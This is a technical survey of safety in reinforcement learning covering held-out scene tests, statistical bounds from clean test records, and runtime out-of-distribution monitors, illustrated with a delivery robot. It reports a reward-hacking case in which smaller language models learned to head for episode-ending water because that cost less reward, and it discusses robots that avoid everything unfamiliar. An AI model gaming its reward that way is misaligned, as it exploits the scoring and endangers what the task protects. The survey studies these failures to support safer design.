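*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, June 2026) presents a method that uses the agent's own record to decide which scenes need more practice. The method starts from a *barrier certificate*, a function that gives every state a score. If a state scores zero or more, the policy behaves safely from that state and the next state also scores zero or more, so a robot that starts in one of these states should stay among them.

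An exact certificate cannot be obtained when outcomes are random and the dynamics are unknown, so Prashant and Easwaran estimate two approximate ones, one strict and one lenient. The strict certificate allows fewer violations and encloses a smaller region than the lenient one. They call the states between the two boundaries *tentatively unsafe* because the sampled runs do not show whether the policy is safe there.

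1. Train the policy for 100,000 episodes with PPO. Meanwhile, train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an image from such a list. Similar images get similar numbers.
2. Run the trained policy 1,000 times and label each whole run safe or unsafe. Labelling whole runs makes it possible to enforce limits on things like average speed, which no single state reveals.
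3. Fit both certificates as linear functions of the compressed states. The strict region grows outward from the starting states, and the lenient region shrinks inward towards them.
4. Count the violations and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a run is unsafe.
5. Find the tentatively unsafe states and their close neighbours, and look up which starting states led to them.
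6. Train for another 100,000 episodes from those starting states, then calculate the bounds again.

For example, if the delivery robot's trips from the mailroom often passed close to the stairwell, the second round of training would include more trips from the mailroom.

Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. The table gives the bounds on the probability of an unsafe run. Curriculum adversarial training, the strongest rival method, trains the agent against deliberate disturbances.

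| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Second phase with ordinary PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Second phase with curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Second phase with scenario generation | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole, slightly larger gains than with ordinary PPO. Targeted practice helped more than the same amount of extra training, but an upper bound of 0.18 on the probability of an unsafe run still allows almost one in five.

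The guarantee assumes that runs sampled in training represent those in deployment. This assumption fails if, for example, a builder leaves a glass panel in the corridor, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. The autoencoder doesn't solve this problem, because it learns from images the agent has already seen. It can produce variations on familiar corridors, but it has no examples of glass to learn from. The version described above also starts training runs only from recorded states. In another version, an expert starts the agent directly in a generated state. This requires a highly configurable simulator, and Prashant and Easwaran consider it impractical for large, changing environments without one.

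### Three levels of held-out test

A held-out scene can differ from the training scenes by a little or a lot.

| What is new | Example for the delivery robot | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A puddle around a different corner | The robot memorised routes or positions |
| A kind of harmless object | A paper bag on the floor | Anything strange makes it stop, detour or drive erratically |
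| A kind of hazard | A glass panel | What it learned about puddles doesn't carry over to glass |

A good result at one level is weak evidence about the next. A robot may avoid puddles wherever they appear because it has learned to recognise wet floor, which doesn't help it avoid dry glass.

The test with harmless objects is necessary because a robot that refuses to approach anything unfamiliar will pass every hazard test, as it would have in Lavaland. Without this test, the designer can't tell whether the robot is recognising hazards or just avoiding everything new. It is easy to leave out because it seems to have little to do with safety. The hazard test needs a record of damage separate from the robot's cost signal.

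The label "out-of-distribution" is not enough to identify the level of a test. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents with obstacles and goals near the centre of the map, then moves them, and calls this a structural out-of-distribution test. It treats held-out target speeds for two simulated robots as unseen tasks from the same distribution, and describes them as the easier test. The harder test is still a test of new layouts. Whether an object is new also depends on all of the agent's training data. A robot policy built on a model trained on internet images may have learned a good deal about glass even if its safety training included none.

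### The lava world of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, showed that a small change of layout can defeat a trained agent. It presents a set of simulated worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In the *lava world*, the agent has to get past a lake of lava to a goal. It gains 50 points at the goal and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The bridge over the lake is always in the same place during training, but in the test it is randomly placed one cell higher or lower.

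"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two leading algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. In the test, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

If an agent trains on only one layout, the rules "go right along this row" and "go right wherever there is no lava" lead to the same moves and the same reward. Training therefore does not favour the second rule, which is the one that works when the bridge across the lava moves. Leike and colleagues describe two ways to pass this test. The agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can choose a route far enough away that a small shift in the lava does no harm. They deliberately avoided training on many versions of the lava lake because the test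 would then not require very strong generalisation. Developers who want a safe robot have good reason to include many versions, since the robot would then depend less on strong generalisation.

### Familiar lava in unfamiliar grids

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied how many training environments are enough when an agent can practise in only a limited number. Within each experiment, all the environments had the same rewards and transition dynamics and differed only in their starting state, so any unfamiliar scene was a new state governed by the same rules. The agent had one episode in each test environment, without learning further.

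The first experiments used 5 by 5 grids, each with one lava cell and one goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, entering the lava lost 1, and running out of time after 50 steps earned 0. Kenton and colleagues counted lava as a catastrophe and a timeout as an acceptable failure. In the Full version, the agent saw the whole map. In the harder Reveal version, it started with a partial map and uncovered more through a 3 by 3 window as it moved.

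Their baseline, DQN, estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest. After training on 1,000 grids, it still entered lava in unseen test grids. They report that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) reached perfect generalisation in similar grids with 10,000 training environments. Enough variety in training can therefore solve a problem this small, but few designers could model 10,000 buildings.

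They then tried several inexpensive modifications.

**Ensembles.** They trained nine networks, each from a different random initialisation, and either averaged their Q-values or let them vote on the action. Suppose eight networks value a step left into lava at −0.9 and one mistakenly values it at 0.8. The average is about −0.71, so the agent goes elsewhere. With voting, if each network independently chose wrongly 20% of the time, a majority of the nine would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In practice, networks trained on the same grids share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

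**A blocking classifier.** During training, they stored every state-action pair with a label for whether it led to catastrophe. They then trained a separate network to predict the label. At test time, this *blocker* checks the action with the highest Q-value. If the predicted probability of catastrophe is above a threshold, the blocker checks the next-best action, and so on. If no action passes, the episode ends.

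Dropout, a common way to discourage memorisation, switched off a random fifth of the units in some layers while a single network was training.

Most of these methods led to fewer catastrophes than plain DQN, even with very few training grids. Kenton and colleagues describe the reduction as significant, though they give the catastrophe rates only as plotted curves. No method solved every test grid. The blocker reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent using it reached the goal less often than plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms and ended some episodes that would have succeeded.

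The second set of experiments used *CoinRun*, a procedurally generated game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. The agent received an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chose among six actions. The researchers trained five PPO agents on each of four training sets, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, then combined the five agents by averaging or by majority vote. The ensembles did slightly better than single agents when trained on 10 levels, but they did not significantly reduce catastrophes overall. Agents with dropout did worse than the unmodified agents.

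Their proposed explanation is timing. In the grids, a catastrophe comes exactly one step after the mistake. In CoinRun, the mistake is a jump that lands the agent in lava several steps later. The obvious danger signs come after the jump, when the agent can no longer save itself. A blocker like the one in the grids would not help much, because it learns from the last action before the catastrophe, when the agent is already falling. To prevent the fall, it would have to judge before the jump whether the agent would clear the lava, on a level it had never seen.

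Timing is a plausible cause, but the experiments don't isolate it. CoinRun also had more complex images, a different learning algorithm and five agents in each ensemble instead of nine. A grid world where the agent slides for several steps before entering the lava would be a cleaner test.

Although the CoinRun ensemble did not choose better actions, it contained useful information about danger. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state, which is the reward it expects from there. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these estimates into a warning score, U = αμ + βσ, where α and β are weights. They ran the averaged agent once on each of 1,000 test levels and checked how well the score predicted a catastrophe within a given number of steps.

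For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement σ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. Predictions were also much better at one step than at ten, which fits the explanation based on timing. One step before a catastrophe in CoinRun, the character is usually in mid-air, so the most accurate warnings come too late for its own actions to help. They would be more useful for a machine that can still brake at that point.

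The hazard in all of these experiments was lava, which the agents had met many times in training. Kenton and colleagues tested whether an agent can avoid dangers it already knows when the surroundings are new. Their results show that even this isn't guaranteed, but they don't measure how an agent would treat a hazard it had never met, such as a glass panel.

### Language models and newer robots

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. At each step the model received the grid as characters, the symbol for its own position and the four possible moves, but no rules or goal. In the lava world, where a perfect score is about 40, the models averaged:

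| Model | Average return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that the agent was under a gap in the lava when it was still under a lava cell, and then moved the agent up. In another, it went around the lava and reached the goal in ten steps. The model could recognise lava but couldn't reliably track its own position.

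These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017. The language models had no practice in the lava world, so their scores measure how well they handle an unfamiliar task, not how well they adapt to a change from a training layout. All four models date from 2025. Çağatan and Zhao describe the moved obstacles as "changed dynamics", although only the layout is new and each action has the same effect as before. They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. This training succeeded most clearly in the lava world, where validation scores rose closely behind training scores.

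Much recent work on robots uses *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang and colleagues report that their constrained training reduced the cumulative cost of violations by 83.58% compared with the best existing method, and increased task success by 3.85%. The project page gives a cumulative cost of 2.20 in a test of extreme failures, against 71.68 for the earlier method. Their out-of-distribution tests vary features such as lighting, material and colour. A robot in a real home needs to cope with such changes, but they alter how the scene looks without adding a new danger.

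*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses the same benchmark as Zhang and colleagues, with procedurally generated indoor scenes and 200 held-out tasks. These tasks introduce no new categories of hazard, because the benchmark defines the categories in advance: corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, critical points and dangerous equipment.

A robot arm in *SafeDojo* (2026) had to complete tasks without touching obstacles. The researchers trained it inside a video model that predicts what the camera will show after each movement, with a Lagrangian penalty on the predicted chance of contact. The obstacles stood near the target object in training, but in the test they stood farther from it and in the arm's path. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

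| Policy | Obstacles as in training | Obstacles moved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations only | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 49.6 |

When the obstacles were moved, SafeDojo's lead over the policy trained only by imitation fell from 14 percentage points to 6, so more than half of its advantage depended on the training placements. SafeVLA kept its smaller lead of 6 points. SafeDojo's own score dropped only a little, but the moved obstacles were apparently easier to deal with, since the imitation policy improved. The lead over that policy is therefore a better measure of how much of the safety training carried over than the raw scores are.

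In training, *SafeDojo*'s predicted contact cost was 0.101, well within its budget of 0.2. But this cost was the average of the 16 riskiest predicted steps, not the expected total in the real task, and the paper warns that meeting the budget doesn't establish that the original constraint holds in deployment.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, come closer to testing new hazards. They trained a component that intervenes to enforce a safety constraint stated in words. In picking, wiping and block-stacking tasks, it partly transferred to unseen constraints, provided they belonged to the same families as the training constraints. This could help the delivery robot if someone told it to keep away from glass, but in the original example nobody knows the panel is there. None of these experiments tests a robot on a new category of hazard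 that nobody has described to it.

### Reporting harm separately from reward

A single average return can conceal how often an agent causes harm. In the lava world, an agent that spends 100 steps bumping into a wall scores −100. In the failed run that Çağatan and Zhao describe, entering the lava ended the episode at −55. These two invented agents both average about −72.5, Rainbow's score in 2017:

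| Outcome | Return | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 40 | 0% | 10% |
| Stuck at a wall | −100 | 39% | 60% |
| Enters the lava | −55 | 61% | 30% |

Agent A enters the lava twice as often, but the average return does not show this. Replacing a lava death with a harmless timeout would also lower the return by 45, so a designer who looked only at the return would mistake a safety improvement for a setback.

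An agent can learn unsafe behavior when its reward penalizes a catastrophe no more than running out of time. In another of the text gridworlds, an island surrounded by water, Çağatan and Zhao found that smaller models learned to head for the water. They suspect that the models mistook it for the goal because both end the episode. Drowning after a few steps lost only a few points, while wandering until the 50-step limit lost 50, so training reinforced the mistake. In Kenton and colleagues' version of CoinRun, the reward was −5 both for falling into the lava, a catastrophe, and for running out of time, an acceptable failure.

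A useful test report therefore gives at least three shares: episodes that succeeded, failed harmlessly and ended in catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues counted solved levels and catastrophes separately, which showed that the blocker was too cautious. For tasks that continue after a collision, the report should also say how many successes included one. With the moved obstacles, SafeDojo completed 57.0% of its tasks but only 49.6% without a collision. The remaining 50.4% includes harmless failures as well as collisions, so *SafeDojo* also defines a separate measure, the share of all episodes without a collision.

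### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes n independent test episodes without a catastrophe. If the true probability of a catastrophe per episode is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is about 0.3%. At 200 trips a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean an average of three catastrophes every five days. Showing that the rate is below one in 20,000 takes about 60,000 episodes without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe in 1,000 episodes raises the bound to about 0.47%. For a test of 200 episodes, such as the one in *ShieldVLA*, the bound would be about 1.5% even if no catastrophes occurred.

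The theorem that Prashant and Easwaran use gives the same result in its simplest case. With one fitted parameter and no violations in N runs, it requires (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, where ε is the bound and δ the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, ε must be at least 0.7%. They calculate their bounds from a shortcut formula, which gives zero in this case. No finite test can justify a bound of zero, so anyone who adopts the method should calculate from the theorem itself.

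Episodes count as independent only if each one uses a newly sampled scene. Running the robot 100 times in each of 10 buildings gives 1,000 episodes, but if the outcome depends mostly on the building, the effective sample size is closer to 10. Even if the robot never fails in those 10 buildings, the upper bound on the share of buildings where it fails is 26%. One episode in each of many scenes is therefore usually better than many episodes in a few.

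Choosing among policies by their test results also weakens those results as evidence that the chosen policy is safe. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies, each with a true catastrophe rate of 3%, and tests each one on its own 100 scenes. There is a 62% chance that at least one policy completes its test without a catastrophe. The designer should test the chosen policy again on scenes that were not used to choose it.

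Most importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution the test scenes came from. A thousand clean trips through corridors without glass do not bound how often the robot breaks glass. Even if 5% of the test trips have panels in the corridor, the robot reaches one on only about 25 trips in 1,000. If it breaks none of them, the bound per trip is 0.3%, but the bound on the probability of breaking a panel it reaches is 11%, slightly above the 10% that the budget allows at a cost of 1 per panel.

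Setting up the dangerous scene is much faster than waiting for it. Twenty-nine independent encounters without a broken panel bring the bound below 10%, but that many encounters would take about 1,160 trips in ordinary operation. The panels should vary in size, position and lighting as they would in the building. The result would then apply to glass panels, but the designer would need another set of trials for ladders.

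## Recognising an unfamiliar state during operation

Somebody will eventually leave something in the corridor other than the panels and ladders the designer tested. The delivery robot then has to detect during the trip that its surroundings are unlike those in training, so that it can slow down, stop or ask for help. *Out-of-distribution detection* means deciding at run time whether an input is unlike the training data. A detector uses the robot's recent observations and actions to score how unfamiliar the situation is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which studies such monitors for robots, defines the detection time as the first moment the score passes the threshold. To protect the glass, the alarm has to come while the robot can still brake.

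### Comparing a state with the training data

The most direct measure of how unfamiliar a state is is its distance from the training states. The designer stores each training observation as a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the features that a neural network extracts from an image. During operation, the detector calculates how far the current observation's list is from its nearest stored neighbours.

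*Mahalanobis distance* needs less memory because it keeps only the average μ of the stored lists and their covariance Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score of a new list x is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). For a single number, this is the square of how many standard deviations it is from the average. If the robot's speed averages 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, a speed of 1.4 m/s scores 16. The method assumes that familiar states form one roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose half the training images had a brightness near 0 and half near 100. The average is 50, so a half-lit corridor with that brightness scores 0, the lowest possible score, although the robot has never been in one. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag the corridor, but both methods miss a glass panel if the glass changes none of the numbers.

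A density model estimates how common each kind of state was in training. *Kernel density estimation* places a small bump of probability on every training state, adds the bumps up, and uses the negative logarithm of the total as the score. It can represent dark and bright corridors as separate clusters, but bumps that are too wide fill the gap between them, and bumps that are too narrow make every new trip look unfamiliar. The method also works badly when each state is described by many numbers. Neural density models can handle images, but Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, warn that one common type often rates anomalous images as more likely than normal ones.

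Another option is to train an autoencoder on familiar data only. The network compresses each observation and rebuilds it, and the novelty score is the average difference per pixel between the original and the rebuilt version. This needs no examples of new states, but the network may rebuild a new object well, and a small object has little effect on the average. Suppose the error is normally 0.01 per pixel. A panel whose reflections cover 1% of the image, with an error of 0.5 there, raises the average to about 0.015. Dimmer lamps that raise the error to 0.03 across the whole image score twice as high as the panel.

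Rolland and colleagues tested an autoencoder on recordings of a robot arm doing ten household and industrial tasks. Its AUROC was 49.9%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen anomalous frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one about half the time, no better than chance. On a soldering task with fewer kinds of anomaly, its AUROC was 81.1%.

### Disagreement and failed predictions

Networks trained on the same task from different initial weights, or on different samples of the data, tend to agree where they had plenty of data. Their disagreement elsewhere is a rough measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data would reduce. This kind of disagreement improved the one-step warnings in CoinRun. However, disagreement stays low when all the networks make the same mistake, such as ignoring reflections and predicting that the robot can roll through the glass.

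A detector can instead wait one step and compare the prediction with what happened. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, AAMAS 2023) presented an early version of this method for reinforcement learning.

1. Run the trained policy for 50 familiar episodes and record each state, action and next state.
2. Use 45 of the episodes to train five networks to predict the next state, each on a different random sample. Each network outputs an average and a variance, which allows for randomness in the world.
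3. At each step of operation, draw 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in all.
4. Compare them with the state that actually followed. The smallest of the 1,000 errors is the score, so one good prediction is enough to make a step count as familiar.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on the other five episodes.

The tests of the method used four simulated robots. Each disturbance came partway through an episode and was a change to the mass of the robot's body, a change to its commands or a push on part of it. The table gives the AUROC for severe disturbances, where 0.5 is chance level.

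| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density under one Gaussian | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| The same, with actions included | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Variance of the ensemble's predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Error of the ensemble's predictions | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

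The variance and error scores use the same five networks, so the difference between them comes from checking the predictions against the outcome. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often made similar, overconfident mistakes. On CartPole, the policy corrected the disturbances so well that the states still looked normal, and only a detector that took the action into account could detect the change in how the cart responded. No method reliably detected disturbances of 1%, but these barely affected the policy's reward.

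The paper calls these disturbances semantic, meaning that they alter how the system works. All of them change the dynamics, and none adds an unseen object to the scene. Like the adaptive shield, a model that predicts only position and speed gives no warning of a glass panel before the robot hits it. A model that predicts the next camera image might warn earlier. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) takes this approach, comparing predicted observations with actual ones. An unexpected reflection could therefore raise the score before contact, if the model reproduces images in enough detail.

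### A benchmark from 2026

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight measurements and four engine commands. They fitted each detector to 30 familiar runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine or exaggerated movements. The faults began at step 166 of 500. The table shows results for six of the detectors, averaged over the faults.

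| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Steps until alarm (at most 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted transitions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of a recent time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

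Transition error had the highest AUROC of these six detectors but the slowest alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on familiar data held out for calibration, and scores after a fault were usually higher than normal but seldom passed that threshold. When the fault exaggerated every movement, transition error took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The time-window detector, which summarises recent measurements by statistics such as their averages and slopes, took 27 steps and had nearly the same AUROC. On the hardest fault to detect, which exaggerated movements only when the main engine fired, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.636 and never raised an alarm.

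Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can test well without detecting any fault. Another of their scores, based on how quickly similar trajectories separate, naturally rises during a landing. When they labelled the later steps of fault-free runs as anomalous, this score reached an AUROC of 0.81. They therefore compared faulty steps with normal ones from the same point in a run. The benchmark so far covers one environment and, like the 2023 study, contains no unseen objects.

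### Unfamiliar, rare and dangerous states

A high score means that a state is unlike the training data, not that it is dangerous. Puddles are dangerous to the delivery robot but familiar, so a good detector gives them low scores and leaves the policy to handle them. A state can also be rare without being new. At the start of each CartPole and Pusher episode, the machine moves briefly into a stable position and then stays there. Haider and colleagues found that density detectors gave this normal opening phase higher scores than the disturbances, which pushed their AUROC as low as 0.23 for the mildest disturbances. The delivery robot's density model might likewise raise an alarm every time the robot leaves its charging station. An engineer can recognise this problem by alarms that come at the same point in every trip when nothing is wrong.

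Harmless changes in appearance are harder to handle because they really are new. For Rolland and colleagues' robot arm, someone walking past in the background was a harmless anomaly, while spilling a cup was a failure. Their system, FIDeL, first detects anomalies, then judges whether they are failures. It divides the camera image into patches, compares each patch's features with those from successful demonstrations, and produces a heat map of the most unusual regions. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, receives a description of the task, the current image, the heat map and a matching image from a demonstration. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

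With this filter, FIDeL recognised 85.8% of failures and correctly passed 74.8% of the other observations. The filter removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. The robot arm learned by imitation, but the monitor does not depend on how a policy was trained, so a reinforcement-learning agent could use the same design. For the delivery robot, such a filter could dismiss an alarm about a new poster and keep one about a panel, if the first stage had noticed the panel.

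Some dangers never reach the second stage because every part of the scene is familiar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) studies cases such as a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, which could make a self-driving car brake in the middle of a road. The car has encountered many billboards and many stop signs, but the combination is unusual. In the delivery robot's building, a trolley parked at the top of a staircase might be such a combination. If trolleys appear in 10% of training images and stairs in 20%, a detector that treats them as independent will estimate that 2% of images contain both, even if no training image does.

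Flagging every unseen combination would not help much. With 50 kinds of object there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and most of them are harmless. A person or a model has to supply the knowledge of why a trolley beside a staircase matters. In a driving simulator, the language-model monitor from the 2023 paper clearly outperformed Mahalanobis distance on such cases, although it once misclassified a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard.

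### Monitors that use vision-language models

Vision-language models have learned about glass, ladders and staircases from text and images outside the robot's training, so they may recognise dangers that were not listed in advance. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a two-part monitor called Sentinel. One part checks whether the policy's successive plans agree with each other, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. Together they detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tasks where robots moved and handled objects. When Rolland and colleagues tried Sentinel on their own tasks, it too often classified the situation as normal. They suspect it missed failures that were visible in the image but did not disturb the robot's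 movements. A robot that keeps rolling as planned towards a glass panel would be a similar case.

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested a task closer to the delivery robot's. They gave three models (Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) 34,912 frames from recordings of robots moving among people and obstacles, and asked them to label each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The highest accuracy was 73.37%, but no configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. Unsafe frames were rare, so a model could miss almost all of them with little effect on its accuracy.

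The middle label, "potentially unsafe", was more useful, and an operator could treat it as an alarm. With the longest camera history, Qwen recognised 31% of potentially unsafe frames, and 50% when it also received the robot's motion and lidar data. Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report higher confidence when they were right, but in many settings InternVL reported higher confidence when it was wrong, so an engineer should check a model's stated confidence before relying on it. Farooq and colleagues used the same prompt for all the models and did not train them for the task, so a specialised monitor might do better.

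Part of the difficulty is working out from an image which objects are present and how they relate to each other. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that models identified laboratory hazards well from a written list of objects and their relations, but much less well from images alone. A robot could supply such a list from its object detector, but the list would omit any object the detector can't recognise.

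A less resource-intensive kind of monitor computes how closely an image matches written captions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined one built on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The score compares an image of a simulated race car with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. In recordings of cars whose policies had never used the score, it fell about 20 steps before a collision. It apparently measured how much the image resembled a race car on a track, which changes when a car starts to go off course, rather than detecting the hazard. The fall averaged 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.34, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it was near. Negating the safe captions hardly changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.

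Driving policies trained without a reward bonus had a catastrophe rate of 28.1%. The rate was 19.2% when training included a bonus scaled by the monitor's score, and 17.6% when a constant replaced the score. The last two rates do not differ significantly, so a safer policy is not evidence that its monitor recognises danger. Anyone evaluating such a monitor can run the same check by replacing its score with a constant.

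Timing also matters because large models are slow. *HazardArena* (2026) consults a vision-language model at the start of a task and then about every 20 steps, and makes the robot hold still if the model flags a danger. If the delivery robot took ten steps a second at 1 m/s, it would travel about 2 metres between checks. Checking more often helps only up to a point. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of hazard detection in homes, five frames a second gave the best balance of accuracy and computation. Lower rates missed brief hazards, and higher rates added noise.

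### Calibrating the alarm on familiar trips

Any score needs a threshold for raising the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the highest score recorded on familiar data, which makes the alarm less sensitive as the engineer records more data. Haider and colleagues saw this on HalfCheetah, where the longer episodes contained more random peaks. *Conformal calibration* instead sets the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, and needs only familiar data.

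1. Record n familiar trips that played no part in training the detector.
2. Give each trip one score, the highest it reached at any step.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a false-alarm rate α, multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α), round up, and use the score at that position as the threshold.

With 99 trips and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the next trip is of the same kind as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

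Scoring whole trips matters because a 5% false-alarm rate at each step would trigger an alarm on 99.4% of familiar trips with 100 independent steps. The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With 20 trips, the formula selects the largest score, whereas taking 95% of 20 selects the 19th and gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 trips, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

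Even with the correction, 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 trips the engineer might have recorded. For any one set, the long-run rate will usually be between about 2% and 9%. The calculation also assumes that familiar trips stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings break this assumption, so engineers may need to recalibrate. A sudden rise in alarms on ordinary trips suggests that recalibration is needed.

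Conformal calibration limits false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee that the detector will notice new states. A detector that gave every trip a random score would have exactly the guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate, but it would also notice only 5% of glass panels. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that other researchers have calibrated the miss rate instead, which requires examples of unsafe states. The designer could get these examples by staging encounters with panels, but the resulting miss rate would apply only to similar panels, not to ladders.

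### Choosing a threshold when errors have different costs

Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 trips include a new state. A detector that catches 90% of new states and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar trips will produce:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trips with a new state | 18 | 2 |
| 980 familiar trips | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct, because familiar trips far outnumber trips with new states. If new states appeared on one trip in 1,000, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct at the same detection rates. Many of the correct alarms will also be about harmless things such as posters. Staff who answer 67 alarms to find a few real dangers may start to ignore the alarms.

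The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Write ρ for the share of trips with a new state, D for the share of these that the detector catches, and F for the false-alarm rate. The expected loss per trip is

ρ(1 − D) × (loss from a miss) + (1 − ρ)F × (loss from a false alarm),

where the loss from a miss is the extra harm compared with a correct alarm. Suppose that testing gives three possible settings for the same detector. The table shows the results for 1,000 trips with 20 new states, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1.

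| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses | Best setting if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 9.8 | 8 | Less than 6.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 49 | 2 | 6.5 to 92 |
| 20% | 98% | 196 | 0.4 | More than 92 |

The first setting may be best if a miss means crushed cardboard, but the last is best if it means an injury, even though the robot then interrupts a fifth of its ordinary trips. The designer can make these interruptions less disruptive by choosing a milder first response to an alarm, such as slowing down for a few metres while a slower monitor examines the scene.

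The budget can rule out some settings however much or little false alarms matter. At a cost of 1 per broken panel, the delivery robot may break at most one in ten of the panels it reaches. If it breaks every panel the detector misses and stops for all the others, the detector has to catch at least 90% of panels in time to brake, and the first setting catches fewer. At a cost of 10 per broken panel, the robot may break only one in a hundred, and none of the three settings meets the budget.

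## Overriding unsafe actions near unfamiliar states

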